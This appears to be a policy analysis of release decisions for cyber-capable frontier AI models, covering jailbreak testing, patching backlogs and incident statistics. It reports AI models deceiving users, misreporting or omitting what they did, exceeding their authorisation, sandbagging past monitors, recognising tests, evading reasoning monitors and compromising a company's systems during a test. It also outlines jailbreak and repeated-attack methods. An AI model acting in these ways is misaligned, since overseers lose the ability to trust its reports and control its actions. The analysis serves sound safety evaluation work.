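Showing that a model lacks a capability is harder, because the developer may not have thought of the right test. Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of requests about biological weapons. Before launching Fable 5, it tested Mythos 5 and other models on a gene therapy task that involved predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Mythos-class models, which Anthropic had not trained for this, beat specialised protein models. Anthropic said it was no longer certain that the narrow block was enough, which is one reason it launched Fable 5 with a broad one.

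A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that when testers instructed the model to sandbag, it could do so without its monitors catching it. This does not show that Astra sandbags on its own initiative, but a low score from such a model would be weaker evidence of safety than the same score from an older one.

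OpenAI treats a model as having passed a threshold whenever it can't rule out that it has. This is sensible, and it makes the capability premise the easiest of the three to accept for both Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, because each developer assumed that its model was dangerous in cybersecurity and relied on safeguards to contain it.

### What attackers found before the launch of Fable 5

Anthropic published several results to support its claim that Fable 5's safeguards were robust. Outsiders invited to attack the model in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. External organisations that Anthropic had engaged to attack the safeguards had not found one for long tasks either. One partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, writing exploits and evading defences, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The model complied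 with none of the requests, and the partner rated Fable 5's cyber safeguards the most robust of any model it had tested.

But the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak during a brief initial testing period.

Testing for 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak rules out, with 95 percent confidence, a discovery rate higher than about one every 333 hours, or roughly eight weeks of full-time work for one person. This assumes, for simplicity, that testers find universal jailbreaks at random, at a constant rate of *r* per hour. The chance of finding none in 1,000 hours is then e^(−1000*r*), which falls to 5 percent when *r* is about 3 per 1,000 hours.

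The bounty would very probably have exposed safeguards that a capable hobbyist could break in a weekend. But the public has much more time than the testers had. If 1,000 people each spent ten hours attacking Fable 5 after launch, a rate of 3 universal jailbreaks per 1,000 hours would produce about 30. The bounty results are consistent with that rate, but also with a far lower one, or even zero.

One of the world's best attackers can do in an hour what takes a beginner many hours, but Anthropic did not report in its announcement how many people took part or how skilled they were. Attackers also learn from each other, so their success rate can rise after a release as they share attacks that partly worked.

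The perfect score against 30 public techniques mainly shows that Anthropic had blocked known attacks, since a developer can train its safeguards against any technique that is already public. The partner's test also used single requests, whereas a patient attacker can spread a task over a long conversation. Anthropic tested for this with an automated attacker that had 400 turns to complete a simple hacking task and could start again or rewind whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5 resisted this attacker better than earlier public models did. Anthropic said it had not yet seen jailbreaks succeed on more complex and realistic tasks, which suggests that the automated attacker sometimes succeeded on the simple ones.

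UK AISI's result deserves the most weight because its skilled testers made progress toward a complete jailbreak in little time. With more time, they might have found one, or they might have got stuck. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the result, but it released the model before anyone had found out which would happen.

CyberScoop's *Anthropic's new model is Mythos on a leash* pointed out that Anthropic reported testers had found no universal jailbreaks, but did not specify whether they had found partial ones, which work only for some requests. A partial jailbreak may be enough for an attacker who needs one exploit for one target.

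The fallback model, Opus 4.8, also has to be safe because it receives the requests that Fable 5 is not allowed to answer. According to CyberScoop, when given general descriptions of a set of known flaws in open-source software, Opus 4.8 could reproduce nearly 80 percent of them without its safeguards and 1 percent with them. It was also much weaker than Mythos Preview at writing exploits, scoring about 5 out of 16 on one test where Mythos Preview scored close to 10. Sending a dangerous request to Opus 4.8 therefore reduces the risk, because the model is less capable and has its own safeguards, though those can fail too.

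The evidence supports the claim that breaking Fable 5's safeguards took real skill and effort, but it does not show that they would hold against everyone. Amazon researchers had reported a way past them by the time Anthropic restored the model on 1 July. Anthropic said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale.

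### Is the remaining risk acceptable?

Anthropic's aim is reasonable, but it changes what the company has to prove. To check whether Anthropic has met it, an outsider would need to know how much effort a jailbreak takes, how quickly Anthropic would notice one, and how much damage an attacker could do in the meantime. The launch evidence is almost entirely about effort. Anthropic announced that it would keep all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that stretch over many requests. That makes detection possible, but Anthropic did not say how long detection would take.

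Stopping misuse "before it scales" is a much weaker protection in biology than in most of cybersecurity. If a criminal uses a jailbreak to write a few exploits before Anthropic closes the account, the victims may suffer badly, but society can usually recover. If someone gets the missing step for making a dangerous virus, closing the account an hour later may not help at all. This difference is a good argument for Anthropic's decision to block most requests about biology at launch.

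A developer can't credibly estimate the chance that a released model will lead to a catastrophe, because too few comparable events have happened, so it would be unfair to demand a number. But a developer can put numbers on parts of the problem. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires staff to choose a measure of how well each safeguard works and set an *efficacy threshold*, the level it has to reach. The suggested measures include how much effort attackers need for each success and how long OpenAI takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak. If OpenAI published these thresholds before testing, outsiders could see whether a model had passed.

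OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra, gives results but no thresholds. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also runs classifiers and monitors accounts, so the share of requests that would get past all its safeguards is presumably much smaller than the 8.5 percent that Astra did not refuse, but the paper gives no figure for the whole system. It also does not explain why a refusal rate of 91.5 percent was good enough, or whether 85 percent would have been.

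OpenAI's written rule for Critical models was stricter than its rule for High ones. In 2025 it had promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026 it determined that Astra might be Critical. By then it had paused some training for two weeks after an incident in July, when AI agents taking one of OpenAI's hacking tests compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. It kept its largest training run on hold until 28 August but continued smaller work under tighter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, still described the framework update as something the company would do in future. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

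Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what counts as specifying a standard. It said the safeguards had to stop malicious users from exploiting unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems and stop the model from taking harmful actions on its own, but that description doesn't set a standard for how reliably they must do so. OpenAI also spent substantial time and money on the problem, with monitoring alone adding roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

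OpenAI combined safeguards with access limits for the most dangerous work. It restricted advanced cybersecurity use to a small group of testers, with a wider programme for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI accepted that this would prevent some legitimate defensive work. The arrangement resembles Anthropic's division between Fable and Mythos.

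### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long used safety cases in industries such as nuclear power. Their main advantage over a list of test results is that the developer must explain how each result supports the conclusion, so a reviewer can see where a step is missing.

A safety case for Fable 5 might start with the claim that no one will use the model to cause a catastrophic cyberattack. A supporting claim would be that Anthropic will catch anyone who finds a jailbreak before serious harm follows. The bug bounty partly supports this second claim because it suggests that finding a jailbreak takes a while. The claim also needs evidence that Anthropic's monitors would notice an attacker during that time, such as a trial in which hired attackers try to avoid detection. The launch announcement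 didn't include this evidence. A reader could easily miss that, but a reviewer with the argument laid out in steps would probably notice.

A safety case can also be biased, because the company that wants to release the product usually writes it. Someone arguing that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. The format can make a weak argument look rigorous, especially if the reviewers work for the same company.

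In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It conceded that making them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity. The paper was mainly about whether to continue training a model, not whether to release one. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from internal use to outside customers, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

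### When the model's own conduct is the problem

Safeguards against misuse are designed for cases where the danger comes from the user. A model that works for long periods with little supervision can also harm an honest user, by exceeding its instructions or misreporting what it has done. Vetting users doesn't help much here, because a hospital or bank with excellent credentials is just as exposed as anyone else.

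OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. It had planned to release the model in October 2026 and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to exceed its authorisation without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on reporting its work to the user.

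Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. This helps to explain the failure, because a more persistent model may also be more likely to ignore a deliberate obstacle, such as a missing permission. OpenAI could have sold the improvement in persistence, so its decision to hold the model back is some evidence that the conduct criterion affects release decisions.

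It is harder to tell how good safeguards must be for general release. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date. In one test, OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of trials, while GPT-6 Astra never did. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra also received about half as many flags for more serious misconduct as Sol.

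However, Mint reported that in UK AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others depend on. Both findings can be true, because a model that has learned to behave well in one kind of situation may still behave badly in another. OpenAI had based its cheating test on the Hugging Face incident, which it was working hard not to repeat. A developer that tests mainly for its last failure will probably overestimate how well its next model behaves.

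OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reported that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, the new model more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. This looks similar to one of the faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduced these omissions, but they don't protect customers who use the model elsewhere.

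There may be a good explanation, since the omissions could be milder or rarer than GPT-6.1's, and a model can be better overall even if it is worse in one respect. But without a published threshold, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met a standard that GPT-6.1 had missed or OpenAI weighed the faults differently the second time.

Conduct tests also become less informative as models learn to recognise them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes passages from the GPT-6.2 Astra system card reporting that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. If a model behaves well partly because it has noticed the test, its score is a weaker guide to how it will behave with customers. According to the same passages, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than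 Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning.

### An outside check on the evidence

In October 2026 METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assesses Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. The review covers the models' own conduct rather than jailbreaks, so it neither confirms nor refutes the case for Fable 5's classifiers. It is still an example of skilled outsiders examining a developer's argument in detail.

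METR's best guess was that Anthropic's conclusion was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training impressed it. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

The reason a model is safe matters when its developer decides whether to release a more capable successor. If its safeguards work, the developer may be able to reuse them, as OpenAI expects to do for most of its deployments. But when a model is safe because it lacks some ability, each improvement reduces the safety margin, and the developer can't use the last model's good record as evidence that the next one is safe.

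METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The details a developer withholds would therefore not necessarily reassure readers.

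## When the outside world is ready: rival models and repaired software

A model can become safer to release even if neither it nor its safeguards have changed. Keeping it closed protects few people if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, and an attacker who gets access to it will do less damage if defenders have repaired the software it could attack. Both ideas informed the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. Just Security described Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber as attempts to give defenders a head start before malicious hackers had similar models.

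### What an early release adds

*Marginal risk* is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. A developer estimates it by comparing the expected harm with and without the release. If criminals would use the new model for 100 break-ins but could have managed 90 of them with other tools, the release adds 10 break-ins.

A rival model should count as available only if attackers can use it. A model restricted to vetted banks doesn't help a criminal, and a public model helps only if the criminal can get past its safeguards. A restriction can therefore still be useful after another company's model gets the same test score.

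Take an invented example. A developer thinks that opening its model now, with weak safeguards, would add $200 million of damage a month (*h*) until attackers can get an equivalent model elsewhere, *T* months later. The added harm is about *h* × *T*:

- If *T* is 3 months: $600 million
- If *T* is 6 months: $1.2 billion
- If *T* is 12 months: $2.4 billion

Suppose keeping the model closed for a year would cost legitimate users $1.2 billion in benefits. The restriction is then worth it if rivals need a year to catch up, but not if they need three months. The developer's decision depends on its estimate of *T*, which is largely a guess about other companies' plans.

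The example treats the users' loss as fixed. If the loss also stopped when rivals arrived, *T* would cancel out and only the monthly figures would matter. The example also treats the harm per month as constant, but that harm would fall as defenders repaired their software, and it would fall in steps if rivals matched some of the model's abilities before others.

### How long the lead lasted

Some researchers argued in April that Mythos Preview added little to what was already available. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported that the security company AISLE had given eight other models the code containing a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had showcased. All eight spotted the flaw and suggested plausible ways to exploit it. One was a small open model that costs 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models process).

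This is good evidence that the ability to recognise a flaw was already widespread, but weaker evidence that the ability to find one was, because AISLE showed the models where to look. When a different company tested models on another showcased flaw, Claude Opus 4.6 found it in all three runs, but GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Building a working attack, the skill that worried Anthropic most, is also harder than suggesting one.

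OpenAI caught up almost immediately. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 percent of the hardest hacking tasks and Mythos Preview solved 68.6 percent, according to Digital Today. In June OpenAI made its specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and more permissive, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the model beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. But OpenAI also used safeguards and vetting, so these results are little evidence of what capabilities a criminal could get.

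On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that these companies could release the models without safeguards against misuse.

UK AISI's measurements pointed to an earlier date. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Four to seven months after the announcement of Mythos Preview is August to November 2026. UK AISI cautioned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

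That caution seemed justified when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 did complete a simulated attack on a weakly defended corporate network in one of ten attempts.

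The Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reported results from Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to write exploits. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

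Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". The researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. By this measure, attackers had an equivalent of Mythos Preview less than five months after Anthropic announced it, and less than three months after Anthropic predicted that this would take 6 to 12 months.

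Other measures put GLM-5.3 further behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index by the research group Epoch AI. Counting back from August, it matches the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. In tests by the security company Irregular, it completed three of 13 multistage attack scenarios at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had not seen an open-weight model do better, but closed models had begun to show the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

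Anthropic also has a commercial interest in portraying a free competitor as dangerous. But CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, had separately judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Anthropic's June forecast probably overestimated how long it would take for the first rival with weak safeguards to appear, which was the rival that mattered most. The forecast may have been about right for "many" companies, since the clearest matches by December came from only two, OpenAI and Zhipu.

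An estimate of *T* might be wrong by a factor of three or four, but an estimate of *h*, the monthly harm, could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. This counts against the most alarming predictions, but victims often don't learn which tools an attacker used, and criminals need time to adopt new ones.

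GLM-5.3 also caught up only with Mythos Preview, the April model. By the time Anthropic published its comparison, the company had launched Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI had released the much stronger GPT-6 Astra. A developer could reasonably make exploit writing at Mythos Preview's level generally available on the grounds that attackers already have it, while still restricting any stronger capabilities of its newest model.

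### What Glasswing found and what maintainers repaired

The head start was useful only if defenders used it. On 22 May, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Separately, Anthropic had scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which Mythos Preview rated as high or critical.

Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the open-source flaws that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed that 90.6 percent were real and that 62.4 percent were high or critical. The model was good at finding real flaws but often overrated their severity.

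Repair went much more slowly. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14 percent. It concluded that the bottleneck in security was now the human work of verifying, reporting and patching flaws, rather than finding them. A patch for a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

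Anthropic reasonably cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from the May figure, because the industry usually allows 90 days before publishing a flaw and many of the reports were newer than that. By November this reason was much weaker. The table compares flaws of all severities at the two dates. The May figures are quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from that month's version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

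| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6 percent | 12 percent |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of flaws patched doubled. Between the two dates, maintainers patched 532 flaws while Anthropic reported 3,491 more, nearly seven for each one patched. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

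The true backlog is probably smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it and Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to them without an outside check. By November, reviewers were confirming 94.2 percent of the flaws they checked, but that rate may not apply to unchecked reports. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, had assessed 25 of them by early November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that he found 19 were not vulnerabilities and the other six were low severity. Curl is only one project, and AI tools had already searched it heavily, but each false report still took up scarce time.

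*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, is harsher. It reports that Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws marked only 217 as fixed, 15 more than in September, and about 1,650 as duplicates. The ledger probably misses some fixes, since VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerability records to Anthropic and Anthropic's dashboard counted 629 patches, but even 629 is small compared with 37,966.

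VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of those 442 flaws, and took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. That may be right, but we would also expect a low number if defenders fixed the flaws before attackers learned of them.

Glasswing's partners seem to have done better than the volunteers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Claude Security, the code scanner, patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model. Anthropic said this was because these companies were repairing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. In May it did not say how many of their 10,000 flaws the partners had patched, so the best-resourced part of the programme is the hardest to assess. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called this kind of secrecy a big problem,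 though details of unpatched flaws would also help attackers.

### How much repair would have been enough?

One purpose of the restricted release was to repair software, but Anthropic never said how much patching would justify general release, and neither did its main critics. In both May and June, it made general release depend instead on far stronger safeguards, which it said no company had yet developed. It launched Fable 5 just 18 days after its May report on patching.

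This is defensible for Fable 5, because the number of remaining software flaws mattered less if its classifiers worked. But Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to succeed, and a successful jailbreak does more harm when software is unpatched. A developer with weaker safeguards should therefore want more flaws repaired before release.

It would be better to base a threshold on a fixed group of flaws than on the share of all discovered flaws that maintainers have patched. Under the latter, a developer that kept scanning would keep adding to the total, and would look less ready the harder it searched. The threshold could, for instance, require patches for 90 percent of the confirmed critical flaws in widely used software that maintainers had known about for at least 90 days. Anthropic's ledger already gives the severity, discovery date and status of the flaws the company has reported, so outsiders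 could check much of this.

The open-source projects would probably not have passed. By November, maintainers had known for more than five months about the 1,596 flaws reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws in that group, they would have covered only 39 percent of it. The patched share of confirmed flaws could be higher, since some of the reports were surely false.

A released patch also protects only the people who install it, and publishing it can show attackers where to look. In another of Anthropic's tests described by Kumari, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 was given public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and a second known flaw. It combined the two flaws into a working exploit in eight hours, which cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's attention. Users who had updated their software would have been safe from an attack like this, so a patching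 threshold should be based on how many users have installed the patch, where that can be measured.

Restricting a model helps protect unpatched software only until attackers can download a comparable one. After that, the software is exposed anyway, which is a good reason to get good tools to more defenders quickly rather than keep the original model closed. Patches made before then remain useful because they stop an attack whichever model the attacker used.

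### The case against waiting

Developers can use marginal risk to justify releases that together cause much more harm than any of them estimated. Suppose two developers each hold back a similar model, and each expects the other to release within a month. Each calculates that going first would add only one month of harm, so both release. If attackers would otherwise have waited ten months for an open-weight equivalent, the public suffers ten months of harm instead of the one month each developer counted.

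Developers can limit this problem by counting only tools that attackers can already get, and ignoring forecasts and rivals' restricted models. The least careful developer can still lower the standard for everyone, and one country can't prevent that alone. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, noted in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* that if other capable countries don't restrict model weights, the risks will persist whatever the United States does. So far, though, standards haven't collapsed. Anthropic still reserved its latest Mythos for vetted organisations in November, months after GLM-5.3 came out.

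A head start also goes first to those admitted to a restricted release. Glasswing had roughly 200 members, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Saxe objected in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that defenders were losing access to the best model just as attackers gained open-weight agents that were nearly as good.

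Members' repairs also protect other people. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, everyone who updates the browser benefits, and most members of the second group maintain systems that many others depend on. Organisations that run old equipment or have no security staff benefit less. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said in IT Brew's *Anthropic’s Glasswing spreads its wings* that critical infrastructure providers find it very hard to patch their systems, and that it was unclear how much organisations with fewer resources would benefit.

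Some systems may never be patched, which is a good reason not to keep the restriction in place until all of them are. A short head start is still useful because defenders can use it to fix the most dangerous flaws first, and to protect systems they can't patch by isolating them or requiring stronger logins.

Holding a model back can also send defenders to suppliers who take fewer precautions. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, not just a few closed-model companies, according to the reporters Baptista and Chen. When Hugging Face investigated the July breach involving OpenAI's models, the safeguards on US models blocked its requests, so it turned to Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

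Such alternatives are now good enough for much defensive work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws planted in test applications and GLM-5.3 found 86 percent, matching or beating five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. The security company that ran the test didn't include Mythos. These models also have drawbacks for defenders. The DeepSeek model strayed outside its assigned task more often than the others, and in Irregular's tests GLM-5.3 repeatedly broke an explicit instruction not to reproduce code from memory.

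This argues strongly for admitting defenders faster, but less strongly for opening the most capable model to everyone, because attackers would get it too. A vetted tier could have met Hugging Face's need during the breach if the company had already been a member or could have joined within hours rather than weeks.

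## What a trial among selected users can prove

A vetted tier gives defenders early access to a model and gives the developer a record of what happens when people use it. Months without an incident are some evidence that the model is safe to open to everyone, but this evidence is often weaker than it looks, even if the trial users behave exactly as the public would.

### The rule of three

If people complete *n* sessions with a model and nothing goes wrong, the incident rate may still be above zero, since a rare event might not have happened yet. Under the *rule of three*, we can be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

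To derive the rule, assume that every session has the same chance *p* of an incident and that sessions are independent. The chance of *n* clean sessions in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean trial would happen only 5 percent of the time:

- (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small

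The limit on universal jailbreaks from Fable 5's 1,000 red-team hours comes from the same calculation, with hours in place of sessions.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. Some surgeons were claiming zero deaths or even zero complications in their operations.

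If an AI model completes 10,000 trial sessions without an incident, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its incident rate is about 3/10,000, or 0.03 percent. At that rate, 10 million public sessions a day would produce 3,000 incidents daily. The trial can't show whether the true number is close to that, far lower, or zero.

The developer would need 30 million sessions without an incident to lower the bound to one incident a day. A pilot with 1,000 users who each started ten sessions a day would take more than eight years to produce that many.

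One objection is that the rule leaves out what people knew before the trial. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using the 95 percent bound to be conservative can backfire when the figure goes into further calculations, and that it is better to use all the available information. Suppose a very similar earlier model caused about one incident per 100,000 sessions over several years. We would then expect no incidents in 10,000 sessions with the new model, and our best estimate for the public would stay near 100 incidents a day. A developer that planned for 3,000 might needlessly hold back a useful product.

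This is a good objection when a relevant record exists. But a developer usually restricts a model because it can do something earlier models couldn't, and that ability has no long record. The rule of three is then a useful check on overconfidence.

### Why a clean trial may not carry over

The rule holds only when events are independent, there are two possible outcomes and the probability is constant, according to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook. A trial of a restricted AI model can easily violate the first and last of these conditions.

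A trial without incidents is better evidence that a model is reliable than that the public won't misuse it, because the developer chooses trial users who are unlikely to cause harm. If one member of the public in 10,000 is malicious and vetting excludes them all, the trial measures only what honest users do, however long it lasts. Glasswing's roughly 200 organisations could use Mythos for ten years without attacking anyone, and Anthropic would learn very little about what a criminal would do with it. It would learn much more about how often the model makes mistakes or exceeds its instructions, since those failures also happen to honest users.

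Sessions aren't independent, because one person's sessions tend to be alike. If 1,000 people each complete ten sessions without harm, and the danger depends mostly on who the user is, the trial is closer to 1,000 observations than to 10,000. The 95 percent upper bound on the share of users who would have a harmful session is then about 0.3 percent.

Attackers can also try repeatedly, so the success rate for a single attempt can greatly understate the danger from a persistent attacker. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which a single strong attack got past Opus 4.5's safeguards 4.7 percent of the time. Attackers succeeded 33.6 percent of the time with ten attempts and 63 percent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38 and 99 percent, so some targets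 resisted repeated attacks much better than independence would predict.

A small trial may also attract no attackers. Few criminals will spend weeks working out how to exploit a product with 1,000 users, but many might if it had 10 million. General release can therefore raise the incident rate.

The bound also depends on how many incidents are detected. If the developer detects only one in ten, the bound after 10,000 sessions with no detected incidents is 0.3 percent instead of 0.03 percent, which is consistent with up to 30,000 incidents a day in the example above. Misuse is especially hard to count, because someone can get an exploit from a model today and use it months later without the developer connecting the two.

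Finally, the public may get a different product from the one in the trial. Glasswing's partners had nine weeks of experience with Mythos Preview when Anthropic launched Fable 5, but this provided little evidence about Fable 5's new classifiers, on which the public release depended.

### Airliners with two engines

Aviation regulators have long used experience under numerical limits to decide when to relax them. From 1953, US rules generally kept two-engine airliners within 60 minutes' flying time of an adequate airport, at the speed they can fly on one engine. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later allowed longer distances under a programme called *ETOPS*, originally short for extended twin-engine operations. According to the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the agency permitted 75 minutes in the Caribbean in 1977, 120 minutes in 1985 and 180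 minutes in 1988. The 2007 rule made still longer flying times from an airport possible.

The further an aircraft may be from an airport, the more reliable its engines have to be. The FAA's *Appendix K to Part 25* sets these limits for each combination of aircraft and engine:

| Longest permitted diversion | Maximum engine shutdowns in flight, per 1,000 engine-hours |
|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 |
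| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 |
| Beyond 180 minutes | 0.01 |

A simplified calculation shows why the limit falls. On a ten-hour flight, two engines run for a total of 20 engine-hours. At 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, the chance that one of them stops is about 1 in 1,000, and the chance that the other then stops during a two-hour diversion is about 1 in 10,000. The chance of both is therefore about 1 in 10 million. With the same engines and a three-hour diversion, the risk would be 50 percent higher. At the stricter rate of 0.02, the risk with a three-hour diversion falls to about 1 in 42 million.

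The calculation assumes that the engines fail independently, which isn't always true. In August 2001, a fuel leak that the crew didn't know about stopped both engines of an airliner, which had to land without power in the Azores. A universal jailbreak is a similar problem for AI developers, because one discovery can defeat the safeguards for many requests and users at once.

Under the standard method, a new combination has to accumulate at least 250,000 engine-hours across the world's fleet, though the FAA can accept fewer if other evidence compensates. The manufacturer must also investigate shutdowns and, with some exceptions, find a fix for each cause. If the engines ran for 250,000 hours without a shutdown, the rule of three would give an upper bound on the shutdown rate of 0.012 per 1,000 hours. So 250,000 hours is enough to test the limit of 0.02, but not quite enough to test the limit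 of 0.01.

The FAA applies the limit to the measured shutdown rate rather than to an upper bound on the true rate. A fleet with five shutdowns in 250,000 hours exactly meets the limit of 0.02 per 1,000 hours, although its true rate could plausibly be twice as high. The rule is therefore less strict than it first appears, and the investigation of each shutdown has to partly compensate for that.

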